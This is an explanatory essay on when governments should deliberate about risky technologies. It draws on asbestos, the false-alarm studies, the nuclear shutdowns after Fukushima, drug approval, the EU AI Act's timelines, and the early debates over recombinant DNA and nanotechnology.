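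In 1898, about 20 years after asbestos mining began in Canada, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. In 1906 a doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of the ten people working in an asbestos carding room when he started there. Nobody checked the story, and the inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

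A British government study in 1930 found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. Dust regulations followed in 1931, but by 1968 the authorities had brought only two prosecutions for breaching them. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos also caused mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, sometimes after only months of exposure. Britain's complete ban took effect in 1999, and the European Union gave its members until 2005 to ban it too.

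Gee and Greenberg put the likely toll of asbestos in the EU at 250,000 to 400,000 deaths over about 35 years. At €1 million per life, a common value in transport studies, the higher figure amounts to €400 billion. Even the higher death toll may be far too low. World Commerce Review's *Asbestos*, using 2019 estimates from the Global Burden of Disease project, gives about 90,000 deaths a year in the EU. At that rate, the toll would reach 400,000 in less than five years. Much of the difference probably comes from lung cancers, which are hard to attribute to asbestos because smoking also causes them. Asbestos mines still produced 1.3 million tonnes worldwide in 2023, according to OSHwiki, an encyclopedia run by the EU's workplace safety agency.

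A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that if the Dutch had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, they would have avoided 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030, and 41 billion of the 67 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. These figures exclude the price of substitutes and the benefits of asbestos, which insulated boilers, slowed fires and made brakes more reliable. Some American oil refineries were using mineral wool in the 1940s, and substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s, so a ban in 1965 might have been difficult for some users. But employers could have controlled the dust much better decades earlier.

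Part of the delay arose because the disease appeared 10 to 40 years after exposure. By the time doctors had evidence of harm, factories were usually less dusty, so employers could say that current conditions were safe. Nobody could prove them wrong for another 20 to 40 years. Meanwhile, workers, their families and the health service bore most of the costs. The profits of Turner Brothers, a large British manufacturer, peaked at almost £9 million a year in 1965, but the company did not arrange to pay claims, of up to £1 billion, until 1994.

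The asbestos case shows how much harm can result from ignoring a correct warning. But the European Environment Agency's collection can't be used to estimate how often warnings are correct, because the agency mostly selected cases in which they were.

### Four false alarms among 88

While preparing the first volume, the agency's editors asked industry representatives for cases of unnecessary precaution, but received no suitable examples. The second volume therefore includes a review of false alarms, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which builds on their 2007 article with Krayer von Krauss, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

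The researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that someone had described as overregulation. They found 88. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if the authorities had imposed some measure and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk did not exist. Their list divides as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
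| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulation followed the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, and that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

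The selection of cases doesn't support that conclusion. Most of the 88 came from four works, so the result mainly shows how often the complaints in those works passed a strict test. To find out how often precaution is mistaken, researchers would need a representative sample of precautionary rules, including the many that no book has covered. To find out whether failing to regulate is the more common mistake, they would also need a comparable sample of decisions not to regulate, rather than a collection of disasters.

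The test for a false alarm also keeps the count low. Restricting a product can't count as a false alarm while scientists disagree about its safety, and safety is very hard to establish. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If all 32 uncertain cases turned out to involve regulation of something harmless, false alarms would rise from four to 36, or 41% of the list. Even that count would exclude costly rules against risks that are real but tiny.

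Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the researchers classified some risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they do not accept that this would change the overall result.

Their review is more convincing as a criticism of the original complaints. Writers who accused governments of excessive precaution had cited as examples acid rain, the ozone layer, and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, as well as 11 scares that led to no regulation.

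The swine flu case shows why acting on a false alarm is not necessarily a bad decision. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu strain similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire US population. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. It affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. By mid-December officials knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal.

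Federal and state agencies spent about $125 million on the programme, and the lawsuits probably cost another $100 million. The flu pandemic of 1968 cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, the programme was worth its financial cost as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 12%. Since several respected theories predicted a pandemic, Hansen and Tickner reasonably doubt that the decision was an overreaction.

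One member of the government's advisory committee suggested the less drastic option of producing the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. By some accounts, the head of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues discussed this only during a break, and rejected it because distribution would take too long. Storage would have prevented the vaccine injuries, at the risk of protecting people too late if the pandemic had come.

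### Deaths after the nuclear shutdowns

Hansen and Tickner did not count resistance to nuclear power as a false alarm, because accidents and radioactive waste are real dangers. But precaution can do more harm than good even when the danger is real. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, Germany and Japan closed reactors, which allowed economists to measure some of the harm from the closures.

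Within months of the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors and planned to phase out the rest. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) used hourly data and machine learning to estimate how much electricity each power plant would have produced with and without the closures. They found that coal-fired plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The working paper put the social cost at $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The version published in 2022 put it at €3–8 billion a year, still mostly from those deaths.

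*Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) explains that the benefits of the closures, a lower risk of accidents and less waste to store, are harder to quantify. Even so, the economists argue that officials would have to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

If a major accident would cost €500 billion, the closures would have to remove a 0.6% to 1.6% annual chance of one to justify their cost of €3–8 billion a year, ignoring the savings on waste. That means one accident every 60 to 170 years from about half of Germany's reactors. If an accident would cost ten times as much, a tenth of that risk would be enough. The study provides good evidence about the cost of the closures, although the range is wide and the first estimate was higher. Whether the policy was worthwhile also depends on the small probability of a major accident, which cannot be estimated from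 power plant data.

Japan gradually shut down all its reactors, and the government urged people to save electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions and periods with different savings targets and found that the campaigns significantly increased deaths, especially on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. eceee's *Energy saving policies could put lives at risk as global heating intensifies* reports the estimate as 7,710 premature deaths a year, about 60% of them in summer.

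*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examines deaths from cold after the Fukushima accident. Fossil fuels replaced nuclear power and made electricity more expensive, so people used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper estimates at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, slightly more than the 1,232 deaths linked to the evacuation around Fukushima.

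Both studies have to separate the effects of using less electricity from everything else that changed after a huge earthquake and tsunami. He and Tanaka's estimate also includes the effect of the campaigns, which the government could have run differently, for example by telling elderly people to keep their air conditioning on. Both countries also abruptly removed a power supply people already relied on. A country that declines to build its first reactor may also lose a great deal, but it does not face a sudden shortage.

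### Waiting for medicines

Researchers have studied the cost of delay most closely in medicine, where both mistakes can kill.

American drug regulation owes much of its present form to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around 1960. The United States largely escaped because a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules by requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs then fell by more than half, and concluded that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. But Peltzman compared the years before and after the law, so part of the decline may have had other causes, such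 as a shortage of promising discoveries.

From 1992 the FDA could charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the resulting faster access to drugs was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Drugs that the agency approved under the new system and later withdrew as unsafe caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years. The comparison is indirect, because the study calculated the benefit by converting economic gains to patients and companies into years of life, not by counting patients who lived longer. Still, the reform suggests that some of the earlier delay came from a lack of staff, which a government can fix without accepting weaker evidence.

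### How regulation affects invention

Regulation can also discourage invention. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied French labour rules that apply to companies with 50 or more employees. Companies just below that size were less likely to innovate than the general pattern would predict. They also responded less to new demand, since growth would have brought them under the rules. Using a model fitted to these data, the economists estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by about 5.4%. Only incremental improvements declined, and companies that did innovate tended to attempt more radical inventions. The gap below the threshold is visible in the data, but the national figure depends on the model, and safety rules may affect companies differently from labour rules.

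The estimated effect of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is much larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new ones fell by half after it took effect in 2018. In their model, consumers eventually get about a third less value from apps than they would have without the law. The researchers did not put a value on privacy, so their results do not show whether the law's benefits outweighed these losses. The law also affected most of the market at once, which makes it hard to be sure what would have happened without it.

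Other rules have encouraged invention. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) compared companies covered by the EU's carbon market with similar companies outside it. The market increased low-carbon patenting among the covered companies by as much as 10%, without reducing their other patenting. Patents are an imperfect measure because many never lead to a useful product, but the comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a count of inventions after a new law.

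Hansen and Tickner argue that even the four false alarms led to innovation. Cheap saccharin had discouraged companies from developing other sweeteners, for instance, and the swine flu programme left the country with a national disease surveillance system. But they don't estimate what the same people and money would otherwise have produced, so these side benefits may not outweigh the cost of a mistake.

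Policy design probably explains much of the difference between the French and carbon-market results. A company in the carbon market saves money whenever it finds a cleaner way to operate, while a French company with 49 employees can avoid the extra rules by staying small.

### What ordinary cases reveal about extreme ones

None of these technologies ended civilization or brought about a utopia. Like the safe outcome of the Trinity test, that proves little about the next one. If each of 88 technologies had carried an independent 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe, there would still have been a 41% chance that none of them caused one. At 3% each, that chance would have been about 7%. The record also could not have included the destruction of civilization, because nobody would be here to study it.

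The evidence also leaves out extreme benefits, because economists can't count transformative inventions that nobody made the way they can count apps that disappeared from a store. The French finding about radical inventions comes closest, but "radical" there refers to patents that were unusually novel or widely cited, and a patent can meet that standard while falling far short of a technology that cures most diseases.

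Findings about the harm restrictions cause are easier to apply to new cases, because that harm occurs whether or not the extreme outcome was ever possible. A restriction that leads to an old person dying in an unheated flat does the same harm whether the chance of the feared accident was one in a hundred or one in a million. Officials can therefore use past cases to estimate the cost of a false alarm, one of Page's four quantities, and then work out how much risk a restriction would have to remove to be worthwhile, as in the German example. They still need other evidence to judge whether it would remove that much.

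The history of asbestos also offers some evidence of how quickly governments respond. Britain introduced its first asbestos regulations 33 years after Deane's warning and a complete ban 68 years after that, even though workers were falling ill throughout. An unprecedented catastrophe might produce no evidence of harm until it was too late to act.

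## Deciding when to start deliberating

A legislature worried about an unprecedented catastrophe may have to decide when to start deliberating before there are any victims to study. British officials, by contrast, had sick workers to examine during the decades they spent deciding what to do about asbestos.

A legislature should start deliberating before the technology arrives, because making a law and putting it into effect takes years. Meanwhile, the technology spreads, and the people who profit from it or rely on it make it harder to control. Some of the harm may be impossible to undo. A legislature that waits for a disaster will also probably write a bad law, because it will be frightened, rushed and poorly informed.

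This argument supports hearings, research and draft rules, not bans. It is weaker for technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, because a country loses little by waiting to see what goes wrong.

The apparently hurried 1976 decision on swine flu vaccination gives the claim about crises some support. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes a recurring cycle in which people marvel at an invention, fear it, then legislate against it, with examples including the printing press, comic books and deepfakes. These examples show that fear can lead to legislation without much evidence. But Dickinson, a law professor who opposes most technology-specific law, chose cases of overreaction, so we can't infer from them how often laws made after a scare turn out badly.

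### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedy

David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* gives the best-known account of why control gets harder. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow". This is the *Collingridge dilemma*. His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. When later generations could see these problems, many other things already depended on the car.

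Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this. He advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it before it does much damage. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he also recommended keeping several technical options open and, where the cost of fixing a mistake is unknown, choosing options with low fixed costs. He regarded long lead times, very large units and specialised infrastructure as signs that a technology would be hard to change. For example, many small power plants leave more options open than a few enormous ones. He wanted public debate about a technology to continue after its adoption.

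Flexibility costs money, however. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how common and how serious the mistakes will be. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they also could not estimate the cost of monitoring it. But Croy argues that ignorance is seldom complete. In 1990 people could predict the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could predict those of petrol cars. Croy therefore recommends that some of the options under development, though not necessarily all, be easy to correct.

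The dilemma is also milder for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new machine may give off familiar pollutants, whose effects regulators already understand. The hardest cases include scientific discoveries of new ways to cause harm, general-purpose tools whose danger depends on how people use them, and fields with a vague name, such as "AI" or "nanotechnology", that covers many different activities. Legislators have the most to learn about these cases, which is a reason to start on them earliest.

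Collingridge's remedy can't help with a mistake that ends civilization, but it is good advice for governments choosing their own next step. Holding a hearing is one of the easiest decisions for a legislature to correct, because if the worry turns out to be baseless, the legislature has lost only some time and money. The think tank Demos Helsinki suggests that developers and officials work together early and often to test and assess a technology as it develops, since each has information the other lacks. This would help with the shortage of knowledge, but Dickinson warns that large companies tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and frequent contact would give them more chances to do so.

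### How long lawmaking takes

The legal scholar Gary Marchant has written about the *pacing problem*, in which a technology affects society too quickly for law to keep up. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) describes how some problems then fall under obsolete rules and others have no meaningful oversight. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant recalls discussions 15 years earlier in which some people insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. The United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology when he wrote, though it may not have needed one.

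The European Union's AI Act gives a more exact measure of how long regulation can take. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Some bans applied within months, but the main rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, were due to apply in August 2026.

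The Commission then proposed a postponement in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, and moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Systems built into products such as lifts and toys have until August 2028. The rules for stand-alone systems will have taken more than six and a half years from the original proposal to application. Deliberation began even earlier, since the Commission had published a discussion paper in February 2020.

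TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the delay would ensure that technical standards and guidelines were ready before the rules applied. In The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, the lawyer Joerg Heidrich calls the original date practically impossible to meet. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the postponement only bought time and left the Act's excessive demands in place. Whether or not the demands are excessive, much of the supporting work was unfinished when the Act became law. A government can start some of that work early without restricting anyone, although standards are difficult to write for technology that doesn't exist yet.

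Delay also gives the technology more time to become established. Soares (2026) explains in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that systems on the market before the deadline generally don't have to comply unless their makers change them significantly. A hiring system launched in November 2027 might therefore stay exempt indefinitely, which gives companies a reason to launch their riskiest products early.

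International law can take even longer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits these chemicals, in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. But lead times vary. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and the EU needed only eight months to postpone its own deadlines, though postponing deadlines is easier than agreeing on new rules.

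### Working backwards from arrival

Suppose that a technology has a 3% chance of arriving in any year if it has not already arrived. The chance that it stays away for five years is 0.97 multiplied by itself five times, or about 86%. A law with a five-year lead time therefore has a 14% chance of coming too late, even if the legislature starts today. With a two-year lead time, the chance is 6%. The lead times above give these results:

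| Period | Years | Chance that the technology arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: proposal to entry into force | 3.3 | 10% |
| AI Act: proposal to the original date for high-risk rules | 5.3 | 15% |
| AI Act: proposal to the new date for stand-alone systems | 6.6 | 18% |
| AI Act: proposal to the new date for systems in products | 7.3 | 20% |
| Ozone: first warning to signing of the Montreal Protocol | 13.2 | 33% |
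| Ozone: first warning to the Protocol taking effect | 14.5 | 36% |

If the legislature waits ten years before starting on a law that takes five, the chance that this technology arrives before the law is ready rises from 14% to 37%. Waiting adds this risk even though the technology is more likely than not to be at least 22 years away, which a legislator could sincerely call distant.

Preparation is valuable if it shortens the lead time. Cutting the lead time from five years to two reduces the chance of being too late by about 8 percentage points. Suppose that having the law in force when the technology arrives would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the United States by one percentage point. Preparation would then lower the overall risk by about 0.08 percentage points and prevent some 280,000 deaths in expectation, which is worth $2.8 trillion at $10 million per life.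 If the law lowered the risk by only a hundredth as much, preparation would still be worth $28 billion, far more than hearings and a specialist staff would cost.

That calculation assumes that early discussion speeds up later legislation, which won't be true if the delay comes from political disagreement. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) quotes a participant who complained that at least five years of discussion had produced no consensus on how to govern AI. Deliberation is more likely to save time if it produces something a later legislature can use, such as a draft bill, a testing method or trained staff.

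Real forecasts seldom give the same chance for every year, so the legislature also has to choose which date to work back from. Suppose a law takes six years, and forecasters see a 10% chance that the technology will arrive by the start of 2034 and a 50% chance that it will arrive by the start of 2046. If the legislature worked back from 2046, it would start at the beginning of 2040 and have a 50% chance of being late. To keep that chance to 10%, it would have to start at the beginning of 2028.

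The time available also depends on whether "arrival" means invention or widespread use. If an invention takes ten years to spread, lawmakers may have ten more years. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) notes that Narayanan and Kapoor expect a substantial gap between invention and widespread use for AI. Lazar expects a much shorter gap in some fields, because companies can send a new model to billions of people in a software update. A legislature should allow for the shorter gap if the danger could begin in the laboratory or with the first few users.

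### Why governments start late

If prevention works, voters see what it cost but not the disaster it averted, so they can't easily tell a successful precaution from a needless one. They are therefore more likely to reward a politician who handles an emergency well than one who prevents it. Preventing a global catastrophe also benefits every country, including those that paid nothing, so each government is tempted to leave the expense to others. And people tend to judge how likely a disaster is by how often it has happened, which makes it easy to neglect one that nobody has seen.

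For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, civil society and companies. Several thought governments acted only after disasters. In late 2019, a few months before Covid-19 spread around the world, one adviser predicted that the world would take pandemic preparation seriously only after something had happened, as the United States had done with domestic security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Another interviewee said that a health ministry asking for "preparedness" money would face pointed questions about the return on that money, and that budget officials had no standard definition of "preparedness".

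One interviewee blamed a lack of time rather than incentives, comparing lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs" who can only deal with the next problem. The sixteen interviewees, many of them found through personal contacts, can't represent all policymakers, and their interviews don't measure how voters behave. But if lack of time is the main problem, it may be fairly easy to fix, because staff and outside experts can do most of the early work. For example, one interviewee helped a congressional aide change a few words in a directive, which led to significant spending on ethics research even though the member of Congress had little interest in the subject.

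Dickinson, by contrast, complains that politicians are too eager to legislate. Both accounts can be true of the same government if it neglects a danger that seems remote, then overreacts once the public is frightened.

### Objections to early debate

Early debate rests on speculation, and much past speculation was wrong. Lazar recalls predictions that the internet would inevitably trap everyone in echo chambers, and later that AI-generated text and images would destroy democratic institutions by themselves. Lazar thinks analysts should consider plausible extensions of existing systems instead of trying to predict the whole future. They should assume a society roughly like the present one and ask which features would make good or bad results more likely. Lazar calls the range of futures analysts can study this way the *technological horizon*, and thinks speculating beyond it is usually a bad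 strategy.

Lazar's example of success is research on biased algorithms, which showed early on that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against minorities. Lazar credits the researchers with reducing the harm. That is plausible but hard to prove, because neither researchers nor voters can observe harm that was prevented. The method is weakest for extreme outcomes, which are the most likely to lie beyond the horizon. Lazar thinks even radically transformative AI is probably within it, because such systems will resemble today's, but accepts that experts disagree. Legislators can reasonably hold hearings on speculative fears to find out which have any evidence behind them, though speculation is a poor basis for a ban.

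Lawmakers who act early may also choose the wrong categories. Dickinson argues that they lack the detailed knowledge to regulate a changing technology, and that their laws "ossify guesses into rules". One of his examples is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which the US Congress wrote in the 1980s to stop hacking. The Act made it a crime to exceed one's authorised access to a computer. Once almost everyone used computers, courts disagreed for decades about whether breaking an employer's policy or a website's terms of use was enough to commit this crime. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for personal reasons had not broken this law, and noted that the government's reading could make it a crime to embellish an online dating profile.

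This objection is strong against detailed early laws but much weaker against discussion, which gives people a chance to notice bad categories before anyone enacts them. Discussion can still do some harm, because legislators may copy its vocabulary. One of Nathan and Hyams' interviewees said that people who define the terms of a new issue can influence it greatly, but rarely make a difference after political positions have hardened. Early participants should therefore describe specific activities and harms, and keep revising their definitions.

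Dickinson would mostly leave new technologies to the general law on fraud, contracts and injuries, which courts can apply to new facts. That may work well for ordinary harms, but not for a harm so extreme that nobody could sue afterward.

The complaint that future dangers distract from present ones counts against deliberation, since a legislature has limited time. Lazar replies, correctly, that whether attention to one issue takes attention from another is a question of fact that argument alone can't settle. But the interviewees' descriptions of overworked lawmakers suggest that it does. A legislature can limit the distraction by giving the early work to a small committee or a technical office. Some of the work will also help with present harms, because staff who understand how an AI system fails can apply that knowledge to present and future dangers alike.

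Deliberation can also cause needless alarm, even if no law follows. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, for example, persuaded some parents not to vaccinate their children. Hearings about the end of the world could likewise frighten people away from a useful technology, or create demand for the hasty laws that early deliberation is meant to prevent. One interviewee said that talk of global catastrophe "scares" senior leaders, and suggested saying "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Legislators can reduce the danger by asking witnesses for probabilities and by spending as much time on benefits and ordinary outcomes as on disasters. If they can't do that in public, they may do better to commission research first.

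### Waiting for a warning

Many people hope that a smaller disaster will come first and prompt governments to act in time, and sometimes this happens. In 1988 a graduate student accidentally released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer and halted about a tenth of the early internet within a day. The incident led to the first computer emergency response team, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026).

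But governments may fail to recognise a warning, or recognise it and still fail to act. Many hesitated early in 2020 while Covid-19 spread. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first genetically edited babies, although scientists broadly agreed that nobody should try this yet. China made the practice a crime only afterwards. Even the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, an unusually clear warning, did not lead to international control of atomic energy. The United States proposed it the following year, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms and had its own bomb by 1949.

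A warning can also encourage people to go faster. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States spent heavily on science and education to catch up. A frightening demonstration of a rival's AI might have the same effect.

Even a government that always responded well to warnings might not have enough time. The LEAP experts' median forecast is a 62% chance of a smaller AI disaster by 2050, or about 4% a year if the chance is constant. Suppose such a disaster would serve as the warning, and the dangerous technology has an independent 3% chance of arriving each year. The warning then comes first about 57% of the time, and at least five years ahead about 49% of the time. A legislature that waited for the warning before starting on a law that takes five years to pass would be too late in about half of cases, compared with 14% if it started now. The two chances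 are probably linked, though. Accidents may become more common as the technology approaches, which would make a warning more likely but leave less time to act on it.

The ozone negotiations show how early work can make a warning more useful. Governments adopted a general treaty on protecting the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before anyone published evidence of the hole over Antarctica. Because they had already agreed that the ozone layer needed protection, they could then go straight to negotiating specific limits on CFCs, which they signed just over two years after the evidence appeared.

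## Four technologies debated before they arrived

When governments negotiated over the ozone layer, factories had been making CFCs for decades. Debates about four other technologies began at a much earlier stage, before the feared organism or machine existed or while the weapon was still close to a prototype. Scientists working on recombinant DNA paused some experiments, then gradually relaxed their rules. The US Congress funded nanotechnology without restricting it. Governments banned blinding lasers by treaty. The debate about mirror life is still going on.

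### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, and by 1974 they could do this on a small scale. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, an open letter by the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues that July, described bacteria with new resistance to antibiotics and others that carried DNA from a frog. Nobody knew whether such bacteria could be dangerous. The laboratory species, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, and the worst fear was that an escaped strain would spread cancer-causing genes or untreatable infections. The expected benefits were less specific. The 1975 *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* predicted a revolution in molecular biology and significant practical uses, but acknowledged that no practical uses existed yet.

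The letter asked researchers to stop only some of their work. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the halt covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says everyone observed the moratorium and calls it the first voluntary one in the history of science.

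The halt was meant to last until an international meeting could assess the hazards. That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. It drew 150 scientists by the library's count and 134 by Time's, along with some lawyers and journalists. Participants agreed that most of the work could resume if each experiment had precautions to match its estimated danger. These could be physical, such as sealed laboratories, or biological, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines on this model for the research it funded.

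The guidelines allowed scientists to test the fear under safe conditions. In one experiment, government researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into weakened laboratory bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected. As results like this accumulated and nobody fell ill, the NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979. Within a few years, most experiments no longer needed its approval. Congress considered several bills on the subject in the late 1970s but passed none.

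The precautions slowed some research. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments for several months, and in 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to use a high-security laboratory in England. But a rival team made insulin that same year, and American regulators approved it for patients in 1982, so the precautions probably didn't delay this first important medicine for long. Berg became less sure about the halt. He said in a 1977 television interview, recounted in the history of science magazine Distillations, that it had been right at the time but that he didn't know whether he would do it again.

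Critics also say the discussion was too narrow. The organisers left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos says that technical questions dominated the meeting and that nobody discussed who would be affected by the technology. Campos also says the participants started on guidelines only after the lawyers brought up liability. A wider agenda might well have prevented any agreement in four days. But the scientists settled only whether the work was safe, leaving others to argue later about who should control it and what it should be used for.

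The early start meant that laboratories had safety rules before the technique became an industry, and that the NIH could loosen those rules without asking Congress to repeal a law. It didn't avert a known disaster, because the danger turned out to be much smaller than people had feared.

### Molecular nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines small enough to build objects molecule by molecule. If these "assemblers" could also copy themselves, they might make almost any product cheaply and repair the human body cell by cell. But they might also multiply out of control and consume the living world, a scenario that became known as *grey goo*. Drexler worried that governments might use them as weapons, too. Nobody knew how to build an assembler, and researchers didn't move single atoms into chosen positions until three years later.

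The debate reached Congress much later. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, the inventor told a 2003 hearing that most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. He expected a golden age in which people could make almost any product for pennies per pound.

In December 2003, the U.S. *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* became law. It authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for research at five agencies. It also required the programme to consider ethical and social concerns as nanotechnology developed, including its possible use in creating "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Officials had to fund research on these concerns, share the results, and hold regular public discussions, such as citizens' panels.

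Congress also ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the need for standards on self-replicating machines, their release into nature, and defences against them. It ordered another study on whether molecular self-assembly could be used for manufacturing. This was not quite the question Drexler had raised, because self-assembly usually means that molecules arrange themselves, as soap molecules do in a bubble, whereas his machines would put each molecule in place. The council did consider his proposal in its 2006 report, and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing would achieve.

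None of this restricted anyone, and most of the money went to building the technology. The Environmental Protection Agency received about $25 million, or 0.7% of the total, though other agencies also paid for some safety research.

By 2007 the extreme outcomes had almost disappeared from the policy debate. The Joint Economic Committee's *Nanotechnology: The Future is Coming Sooner Than You Think* (2007), a study for members of Congress, found little serious discussion among policymakers of long-term threats to humanity. Yet the study predicted that between 2015 and 2020 devices might roam the body repairing DNA. It also described, without endorsing it, some observers' forecast of a later "Singularity", when intelligent machines would make discoveries too complex for people and progress would accelerate beyond anything in history.

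The study answered three fears that the computer scientist Bill Joy had made famous in 2000. It rejected the fear of grey goo because nobody could make a self-replicating machine and it was unclear where such machines would get their energy. By then even Drexler had testified that grey goo was the wrong thing to focus on. The study treated engineered diseases as a more serious threat, but found no way to avoid the risk entirely without giving up possible cures for cancer. It said Joy was more likely to be right about where AI was going than about the harm it would do, since societies had always found ways to manage their worst dangers.

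That last argument relies on a record that only surviving societies could write. The study was also too optimistic about ordinary harms. It predicted that society would remove a severely harmful product from the market fairly quickly, but this had not happened with asbestos.

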